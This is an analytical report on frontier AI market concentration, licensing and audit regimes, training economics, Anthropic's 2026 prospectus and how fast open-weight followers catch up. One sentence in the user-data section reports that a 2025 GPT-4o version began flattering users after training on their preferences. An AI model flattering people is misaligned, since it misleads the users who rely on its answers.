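# Can frontier AI stay in few hands, move fast and be held to safety rules? Long-run market structures and regulatory regimes

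## What futures are possible for the frontier AI market and its rules?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, trade the lead, while a second group of American and Chinese developers follows some months behind. Governments, courts and the companies have begun to introduce safety tests, reporting duties and limits on who may use the strongest models. Nobody yet knows what kind of market will emerge or which rules will hold. One possible outcome is a constrained equilibrium, a lasting state in which a few developers make fast progress under safety constraints that bind them all. The alternatives include monopoly, cheap and interchangeable models from many sellers, a government project,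 and a halt to frontier training.

Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models, which run in data centres. Customers either subscribe to a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, or build a model into their own software. Those who build it into their software pay for each token, a unit of text, that they send or receive, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received for Claude Fable 5.2, its flagship in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

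The main source of income in frontier AI has already changed once, from chatbots to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks such as writing software. OpenAI led while chatbots brought in the money, and Anthropic overtook it when customers began to pay for agents, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian account of an article in *The Economist*. OpenAI's president says the company now earns most of its revenue from business customers, and ChatGPT has carried advertising since February, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

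Some developers also give away open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Baidu released one in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer can switch off a customer's access to a hosted model but cannot recall a downloaded one, which is much of the reason rules for this market are hard to write.

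### The leading developers

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange, at a value of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It reported about $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies earned 89 per cent of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The analysis covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Meta.

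The lead in frontier AI is short-lived. In November, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, scored it level with Fable, according to TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The rivals also have financial ties to one another. The Korea Times reported that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the listing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030. Microsoft therefore profits from both of the largest sellers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

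### Why market structure and safety rules affect each other

Economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described early on how market concentration can both help and harm safety. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* argues that competitive pressure may lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A firm with few rivals can be more cautious, and it bears a larger share of the damage if its product causes an accident. But it may also grow strong enough to bend regulation to its own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture, and an economy that relies on one or two models is widely exposed to their faults. Rules also shape the market. An expensive safety test is a smaller burden for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue than for a newcomer, while a duty to give rivals access can keep a market open.

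Four market structures are possible. A single dominant firm could supply nearly everyone, because training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a journal study, warns that one or two providers could control a significant part of the whole economy. The market could also remain roughly as it is now, an oligopoly supplied mainly by a few firms. Under commoditised competition, many firms would offer models that buyers treat as interchangeable, and prices would fall towards the cost of running them. A government or group of governments could also take over frontier training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs jointly.

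The possible regimes differ in how much power they give to outsiders. With voluntary pledges, a developer writes its own rules and nobody can punish a breach. Much current practice is voluntary. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR test Fable 5.2 before release. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that apply for it. Disclosure laws require developers to report test results or accidents. Audits go further by having an outside body check whether the developer did what it claimed. Auditors need standards to check against, which are written specifications of what counts as an adequate test or safeguard.

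Licensing also lets a regulator stop a developer from going ahead, and Belfield describes two points where the regulator could step in. Before a large training run, the developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and the regulator could refuse approval, as regulators already can for rocket launches. Before release, the regulator would review independent test results and could demand more tests or safeguards. Utility-style regulation treats the developer like an electricity company. Korinek and Vipra have in mind reasonable prices, disclosure, equal access and quality standards that include safety. Prohibition bans frontier training, either entirely or above some level of capability.

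Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, can accompany any of these regimes short of a complete ban. Courts impose it after harm occurs, so no regulator has to foresee the danger, but it requires an identifiable victim and a defendant able to pay.

Some pairings of market and regime hold together better than others.

| Market structure | Pledges and disclosure | Audit and licensing | Utility-style regulation | Prohibition |
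|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant firm | Weak: customers have no safer rival to move to | Workable, though the regulator learns mostly from the firm it checks | Coherent: the textbook case | Easy to enforce at home |
| Oligopoly | Fragile: each firm gains if it alone cuts corners | Coherent: few firms to inspect, and rivals to compare | Partly coherent: safety and access duties fit, price control less so | Enforceable at home, but foreign developers may continue |
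| Commoditised competition | Weak: too many sellers to watch | Incoherent for models already open to download | Mostly redundant: competition holds prices down | Hard: copies stay in circulation |
| State-led or allied project | Weak: the state reports on itself | Coherent if the inspectors answer to someone else | Redundant: the owner sets the terms | Coherent as a ban on private rivals |

The constrained equilibrium belongs in the oligopoly row, under audit and licensing, perhaps with some utility-style duties. Price control would add little at present, since OpenAI cut its token prices for the new Astra by 20 per cent and Anthropic made Fable 5.2 cheaper than its predecessor.

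Licensing depends on only a few companies training frontier models. Belfield's scheme works because this training needs scarce chips and huge, visible data centres, so regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. He concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms, or methods for spreading training over many sites, put frontier models within reach of smaller groups. A licensing regime that suits an oligopoly could therefore fail without any change in the law if smaller groups enter the market.

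### Four conditions for a constrained equilibrium

A market counts as a constrained equilibrium when four things are true together, over several generations of models:

1. Concentration: few developers hold most frontier revenue and capability.
2. Enforcement: outsiders can verify and penalise breaches by all of those developers.
3. Speed: capability keeps rising near its recent trend.
4. Stability: no developer or government gains enough by leaving the arrangement to break it.

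Of the three, speed has the best measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that the index combines at least four results for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It estimates how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several of them, then gives every model one score, so models that took different tests can be compared. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, but only the differences between scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates.

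According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This rate is the slope of a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. The older type of model improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. At 14 points a year, a year's progress is about 70 per cent of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

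In the data Epoch collected on 1 September 2026, the record was 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, and Epoch gives a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174 for a new record-holder at that date. If new record-holders repeatedly score below the range, or none appears for so long that the old record falls below it, progress has slowed. However, Epoch dates models by their release, so a regulator that delayed releases would lower the measured speed even if developers kept improving their models in private.

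The table gives each developer's best index score in the September data and converts the gap between that score and the leader's into months, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model, to mid-August 2026 | Index score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
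| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Two developers were within three months of the best score and six within half a year, so the number of developers at the frontier depends heavily on the cutoff. Half a year is a sensible one, since a rival that close can still take customers from the leader. The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models, which briefly led the Artificial Analysis index.

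For revenue, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each seller's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and *n* equal firms score 10,000/*n*. Squaring the shares makes large firms count for more. Suppose the frontier market consisted of Anthropic with $17 billion a quarter, OpenAI with $10 billion and a third firm with an invented $8 billion. Their shares would be 48.6, 28.6 and 22.9 per cent, and the index would be about 2,360 + 820 + 520 = 3,700. Dividing 10,000 by 3,700 gives 2.7, so this market is about as concentrated as one with 2.7 equal firms. Five equal firms would score 2,000, which is a reasonable lower limit for calling developers "few".

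Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. Cutting Anthropic's figure by a quarter to allow for this would lower the index in the example only slightly, from 3,700 to about 3,450. Shared ownership matters more, because the index treats Anthropic and OpenAI as independent sellers regardless of any stakes Microsoft holds in them.

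No existing index measures enforcement, but two measures would be enough. The first is the share of frontier developers whose models and internal practices an outside body has examined under a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw. The second is the share of known breaches that led to a real penalty, such as a fine or a blocked release. Because the constraints must bind every developer, enforcement is only as strong as it is for the least supervised one. Tests like those on Fable 5.2 do not yet count toward the first measure if they depend on the developer's consent. Rapid progress makes inspection harder. Between February and June 2026, four successive models set new records on Epoch's index, about six weeks apart, and a thorough audit of one might not be finished before the next appeared.

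Stability is the hardest to observe in advance, though the logic is simple. Let *G* be what a developer gains by secretly breaking the rules, *p* the chance that outsiders detect and prove it, *L* the penalty, and *V* the value of whatever it then loses as a non-member. The developer has reason to comply as long as

*G* < *p* × (*L* + *V*)

If cheating brings $2 billion and outsiders catch one cheat in four, the penalty (*L*) and lost benefits (*V*) together must exceed $8 billion, about half of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. Belfield would raise *V* by making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. A developer that leaves openly, for instance by moving its training abroad, does not need to be detected, so only *L* and *V* can deter it.

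Outsiders can observe exits from the rules, such as a developer withdrawing from testing or loosening its published limits when a rival pulls ahead, or a government exempting its own companies. A useful warning sign is how much delay the rules impose compared with the leader's margin over its rivals. On the August figures, a five-month delay that applied only to Anthropic would have erased its lead over Moonshot and Google as well as OpenAI. Governments face a similar calculation. A state that leaves could gain military and economic advantage, and the only penalty it faces is what other states are willing to impose.

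## Do the costs of building frontier models favour a few developers?

Licensing works best when few companies train frontier models, and the cost of training pushes the market towards a small number of developers. The market can probably still support more than one. The number depends on whether spending on new models grows as fast as revenue, and on who controls the chips and data centres.

### The case for a natural monopoly

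In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania set out why costs could favour a few developers. Training a model is expensive, and the largest seller has the lowest average cost because it spreads that expense over the most questions answered. It also collects the most user data, which it can use to improve the model and attract more users. In 2024 Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that the cost of training keeps newcomers out, and that governments should act before one firm controls the market. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined the conditions for natural monopoly in the same year.

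Korinek and Vipra's 2024 draft, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, reports that the cost of training the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and Google's first Gemini model about $630 million. The draft also describes economies of scope, which are savings from using one asset for several products. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so a developer can spread its training cost over many industries as well as many customers.

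A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more can. Economists call such costs subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs a fixed amount *F* and each unit of output costs *c* to produce. Two firms that produce Q₁ and Q₂ units spend 2*F* + *c*(Q₁ + Q₂) in total, because each has to train its own model. A single firm producing the same output spends *F* + *c*(Q₁ + Q₂), which is *F* less, so one firm is cheaper whenever training costs anything.

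The extra cost of a second developer may still be small enough to ignore. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use rough outside estimates that OpenAI spent about $1 billion training GPT-5 and $5 billion running its models for customers, against more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On those figures, one firm could serve OpenAI's customers for $6 billion. A second firm with its own model would raise the total to $7 billion, about 17 per cent more but still well below revenue.

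Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm can build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison understates the existing developer's advantage, because that developer can run the same model in every data centre it adds, whereas a new rival must also pay for a training run. Their own figures fit the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, though a mild one. They argue more convincingly that competition is worth the duplicated cost, because nobody can predict which research bets will succeed, and several firms can try different ones.

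The estimate of $1 billion is probably too low for this purpose. As Korinek and Vipra point out, published training costs usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it. If the fixed cost were $5 billion, a second firm would raise the total by half, from $10 billion to $15 billion.

Much of the early work on natural monopoly also predates reasoning models and the cheap models of fast followers (developers that match the leaders some months later). Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. This decline helps followers, but a developer that wants the best model must still pay for the newest and largest training run.

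### Why a larger market may not hold more developers

If training costs stayed fixed while the market grew, more developers could afford them. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why larger markets often don't make room for more firms. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of a basic cement plant, and a larger market has room for more plants. But firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and Sutton called these costs endogenous. When the market doubles, a better product brings in twice as many sales, so every firm has reason to spend more on quality, and newcomers must match that spending.

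An illustrative case shows what is at stake. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models and the gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 50 per cent. That leaves $50 billion to pay for research and training. If each developer must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support

$50 billion ÷ $15 billion = 3.3

developers, or three in practice. Each needs about 30 per cent of the market to break even. If revenue doubled and the fixed cost stayed at $15 billion, six could survive. If the fixed cost doubled too, there would still be room for only three.

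The result is sensitive to both assumptions, as the table shows for the same $100 billion market.

| Fixed cost per developer, per year | Gross margin 40% | Gross margin 50% | Gross margin 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 4 developers | 5 | 6 |
| $15 billion | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $25 billion | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In this example the fixed cost is simply given, while in Sutton's theory the firms choose it. A standard contest model, simpler than his own, shows how that choice can cap the number of firms. Suppose firms divide a total gross profit *G* in proportion to their spending on quality raised to a power *r*. If *r* is 1.5, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival earns about 2.8 times as much gross profit. When *n* equal firms each choose the most profitable level of spending, every one of them spends

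F = r × G × (n − 1) / n²

Each firm's share of the gross profit is *G*/*n*, which covers its spending only if *n* is no larger than *r*/(*r* − 1). This limit does not depend on the size of the market, *G*. If *r* is 1.5, at most three firms can cover their spending. Each of the three would spend $16.7 billion if total gross profit were $50 billion, and $33.3 billion if it were $100 billion. The limit rises to five firms if *r* is 1.25, and there is no limit if *r* is 1 or below.

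Frontier AI fits this theory fairly well. Developers can predict how spending will improve quality by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it. Korinek and Vipra note that these laws make large investments less risky. Customers also respond to quality. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models had lost ground to rivals. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model an industry with a similar pressure, in which buyers compare each AI model with the alternatives. An improvement by one developer makes its rivals' existing models less valuable, so every developer must keep investing to hold its position.

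Differences in taste, however, leave room for more developers. Goldstein and Salib observe that some people prefer Claude's manner or its code while others prefer ChatGPT, and that many may pay for both. A developer with loyal customers can survive without matching the leader's spending, which amounts to a lower *r*.

A price war can be a sign of strong competition and still leave fewer developers in the market. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* (2024), a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, counted 14 companies whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. Prices had dropped so far that, according to some observers, leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. Goldstein and Salib treat a later fall, from $10 to $1.25 per million tokens sent to OpenAI's best model, as a sign of healthy competition. But a developer that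 charges little more than its running costs has little left to pay for the next training run.

### Talent, user data and AI that builds AI

Few people know how to build a frontier model, and INET lists talent as a barrier to entry alongside computing power and data. But skilled employees can leave and start competitors. *Who will provide AI to the world?* (Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) notes that former employees of the early leaders had founded Cohere, Anthropic and Adept. Scarce talent raises costs for every developer but gives established ones little lasting protection.

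User data could better protect a developer's lead. In a data flywheel, a better model attracts more users, whose data improves the model further. Hopkins and colleagues argued that a strong flywheel requires a system that learns from its users and improves quickly enough for them to notice and stay. They judged in 2023 that existing models did not yet meet both conditions, because developers updated them only every few weeks.

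In the model of Zhang and Zhang, the outcome depends on whether data accumulates faster than it loses value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer holds 10 units more useful data than its rival, and that old data loses a fifth of its value each quarter. That loss alone would cut the lead to 8 units. If the better model attracts enough extra users to add 3 units, the lead grows to 11, and it keeps growing until one firm has nearly the whole market. If the extra users add only 1 unit, the lead falls to 9 and the firms converge. A small change in the value of user data could therefore determine whether the market becomes an oligopoly or a monopoly.

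Goldstein and Salib think user data now has little value. Developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. This requires good problems and virtual environments where software can check the results, both of which engineers can build without users. Too much training on users' preferences can do damage, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

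Their reply weakens the case for a data flywheel but leaves a financial one in place, because environments and the computing to use them cost money and the developer with the most customers has the most to spend. Another feedback loop doesn't depend on customers. INET warned that a leading developer could pull far ahead by using its own AI to speed up work on the next model. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company warns in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may advance its models faster than it can develop safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

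The same threshold applies to this loop. A three-month lead grows if it lets the developer gain more than three months on its rivals during the next cycle, and shrinks if ideas leak or rivals' AI is nearly as useful. The lead was still passing between developers in November 2026, so any such advantage has not yet been decisive. If one does become decisive, an oligopoly could turn into a monopoly within a few model generations, much faster than through ordinary economies of scale.

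### Chips, cloud and suppliers that compete with their customers

The market for AI chips has been far more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia made 98 per cent of sales of data-centre graphics processors. Google has since become a more serious competitor with its own chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to enter. A dominant chip maker can charge high prices, which raises fixed costs for every developer that depends on it. But it also benefits from having several large customers, so Nvidia has little reason to want a monopoly in models.

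The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and resell Claude to their own customers, but they also compete with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, owns nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon owns close to 11 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial Express, 2026).

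A supplier that also competes with its customers can practise vertical foreclosure: it gives them worse terms so that its own product wins. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to an AI model and also sells an application built on it. The company need not raise its price or refuse service. It can give rival applications slower responses, tighter limits or fewer features, or steer users of its assistant towards its own products. The cost is that some rivals leave and stop paying for access. In Besanson's model, worse service for rivals pays when

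α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers, which depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the underlying model (α), the supplier's profit margin on its own application (*m*), that application's market share (s_U) and each rival's share (*s*). The right side is the loss of access fees, which depends on the price of access (*p*), the chance that a rival buys it (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η) and the quality rivals receive (*q*).

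With the invented values α = 0.5, *m* = 2, s_U = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, the left side is 0.32. If *p* = 0.5, ρ = 0.8, *q* = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the right side is 0.25, so discrimination is profitable. If rivals find it easier to leave and η rises to 1, the right side doubles to 0.5, and the supplier does better by treating them well.

When Besanson applied the model to four companies using data from April 2026, Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to discriminate. Anthropic's incentives were weak in consumer products but stronger in coding, where it sells Claude Code and also supplies the AI model behind competing tools. The ranking rests partly on judgement. Besanson's model also assumes a single supplier, while real customers can choose among several, and software that routes requests between AI models makes switching even easier. The danger of discrimination is therefore greatest for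 products built closely around one AI model.

A supplier can also keep its best model for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Besanson argues that this advantage lasts longer than one from slow service, because competition among ordinary models does not erode it. It also complicates safety rules, because restricting a dangerous model for good reasons can still bring a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell whether the developer acted for safety or for that advantage.

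Similar reasoning applies one level up, between a cloud company and a developer. Suppose Google gave Anthropic poor service and $1 billion of profit moved from Anthropic to Gemini. Alphabet would lose only about $100 million of that through its stake, plus whatever Anthropic stopped paying for computing. The stake is therefore a weak safeguard against poor service, and Anthropic is better protected by its ability to buy from Amazon and Microsoft. A smaller developer with one supplier may lack that option.

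### Evidence from Anthropic's accounts

The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the best available test of these theories. The figures vary in reliability. US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the interim accounts. Estimates of the third quarter and of future commitments come from the press and commentators.

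| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, subject to audit |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion | Annual accounts, subject to audit |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim accounts |
| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Interim accounts |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | Interim accounts |
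| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report |
| Future commitments | $441 billion to about $800 billion | Totals from press and commentators |

The annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the half-year figures from Hindustan Times. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. That charge used no cash and is unrelated to the cost of a frontier model.

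Computing costs nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but revenue grew 14-fold. Computing costs therefore went from about twice revenue to 55 per cent of it. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the market is growing faster than its fixed costs and has room for more developers, contrary to Sutton's theory.

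Anthropic's commitments suggest that its spending will catch up. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts them at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts commitments for computing alone at roughly $800 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year, so even the lower total equals more than six years of revenue. These costs are sunk to the extent that Anthropic cannot cancel or resell what it has ordered, and a rival that wants to match them must make commitments of similar size.

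The accounts do not separate computing for training models from computing for serving customers, so the fixed cost of staying at the frontier is uncertain. Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 was about $18 billion at an annual rate. If half of that went on training and research, the fixed part would be $9 billion, before salaries. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $108 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, close to the $100 billion in the illustrative case. At a 50 per cent gross margin, that revenue alone would cover the fixed costs of about six such developers at $9 billion each, but only three at $15 billion.

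Reaching the frontier has cost investors less than these sums imply. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Many large companies could afford the difference, about $9 billion. A newcomer today would need more, because the leaders can now fund research from customer revenue and have far more capital in reserve. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising another $79.4 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026).

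We cannot tell from one successful company's accounts whether a third or fourth developer would break even. OpenAI has published no comparable prospectus, and Mint reports that its losses deepened while Anthropic made its small profit. Google and Meta do not have to break even on AI because they can pay for training out of advertising, which allows more developers to survive than revenue from models alone would support. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Such support depends on shareholders and lenders being willing to wait for returns. AI shares had already fallen around the world by the time Anthropic filed, as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off soon enough.

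## Can followers and open models keep eroding the leaders' position?

Investors recover the cost of a frontier model only if it stays better than cheaper models for long enough. Goldstein and Salib argue that no lead lasts long, which is one of their main reasons for denying that AI is a natural monopoly. In their account, the leader pays heavily to be first, and fast followers soon offer nearly the same product for much less. They are largely right about how quickly followers catch up, since most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders. But revenue has spread to followers far more slowly, because customers pay most for work that only the newest models can do.

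### Why following is cheap

Capability grows slowly with the computing used in training. The relation is roughly a power law, in which a model's error *E* falls as training computing *C* rises:

E = a × C^(−b)

Here *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.05, an illustrative value, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power has an error 10^0.05 = 1.12 times as large, or 12 per cent higher.

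Small differences in error rates can still matter a lot to customers. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task in 37 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed in only 13 per cent. Followers can therefore match the leaders more easily on short questions than on long jobs, where the leaders now earn much of their money.

Training also becomes cheaper over time. If the cost halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib assume, it falls by almost two-thirds a year. They ask readers to imagine the cost of laying railway track falling this fast in the nineteenth century. A rival could then have built the same line three years later for about a twentieth of the price.

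Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024. It outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, about a twentieth as much. V3 came 21 months after GPT-4, and on Goldstein and Salib's assumption the cost should have fallen only about sixfold in that time. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-4. The rest of the difference in dollars probably reflects cheaper computing and what each figure includes. Critics point out that DeepSeek's figure omits the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits similar costs, and that anyone can now copy V3 without repeating the research.

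Falling costs explain much less when the follower is only a few months behind. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a copy made *t* months later costs k^(−t/12) times as much as the original.

| Delay | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 69% of the original | 55% |
| 6 months | 58% | 41% |
| 12 months | 33% | 17% |
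| 24 months | 11% | 3% |

Many followers could not afford even 55 per cent of a leader's training cost. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing and trails by four months. Falling costs make its budget go 1.4 to 1.8 times as far, which still leaves the leader with an advantage of 5.5 to 7 times. The true gap is somewhat smaller, since the leader also uses its computing to serve many more customers, but followers must be saving money in other ways too.

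### What followers copy

Followers can accept a slightly weaker model, as the power law allows, or copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the computing OpenAI used, though the figure for OpenAI is speculative.

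Leaders read open research too, so the methods followers copy from it also help leaders. Followers also need time to use what they copy. If a training run lasts three months, the leader has three more months to make progress before the follower's model is ready, even if the follower understood the method at once.

Distillation favours followers more clearly. The follower puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

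A model's size limits how much it can learn from a larger model's outputs. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. A follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

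Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several times over, but less than tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, the 5.5- to 7-fold gap would shrink to about twofold, and followers' models being slightly weaker could account for the rest. This would explain how followers stay close without overtaking. It also means their progress depends partly on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models.

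### How far behind open models are

Several groups have measured the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, and its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, adds a separate estimate for cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses different benchmarks for each period of AI development. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days until open models reached closed models' earlier scores.

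| Published | Source | Basis | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Benchmarks for agents | 4.8 to 6 months |
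| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Earlier closed-model scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The four-month estimate favours open models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not clearly better. It counted the two as level if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulations that resampled the benchmark results, so an open model that was probably weaker could still count as level. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

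Open models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Its index also leaves out closed models that the public cannot use.

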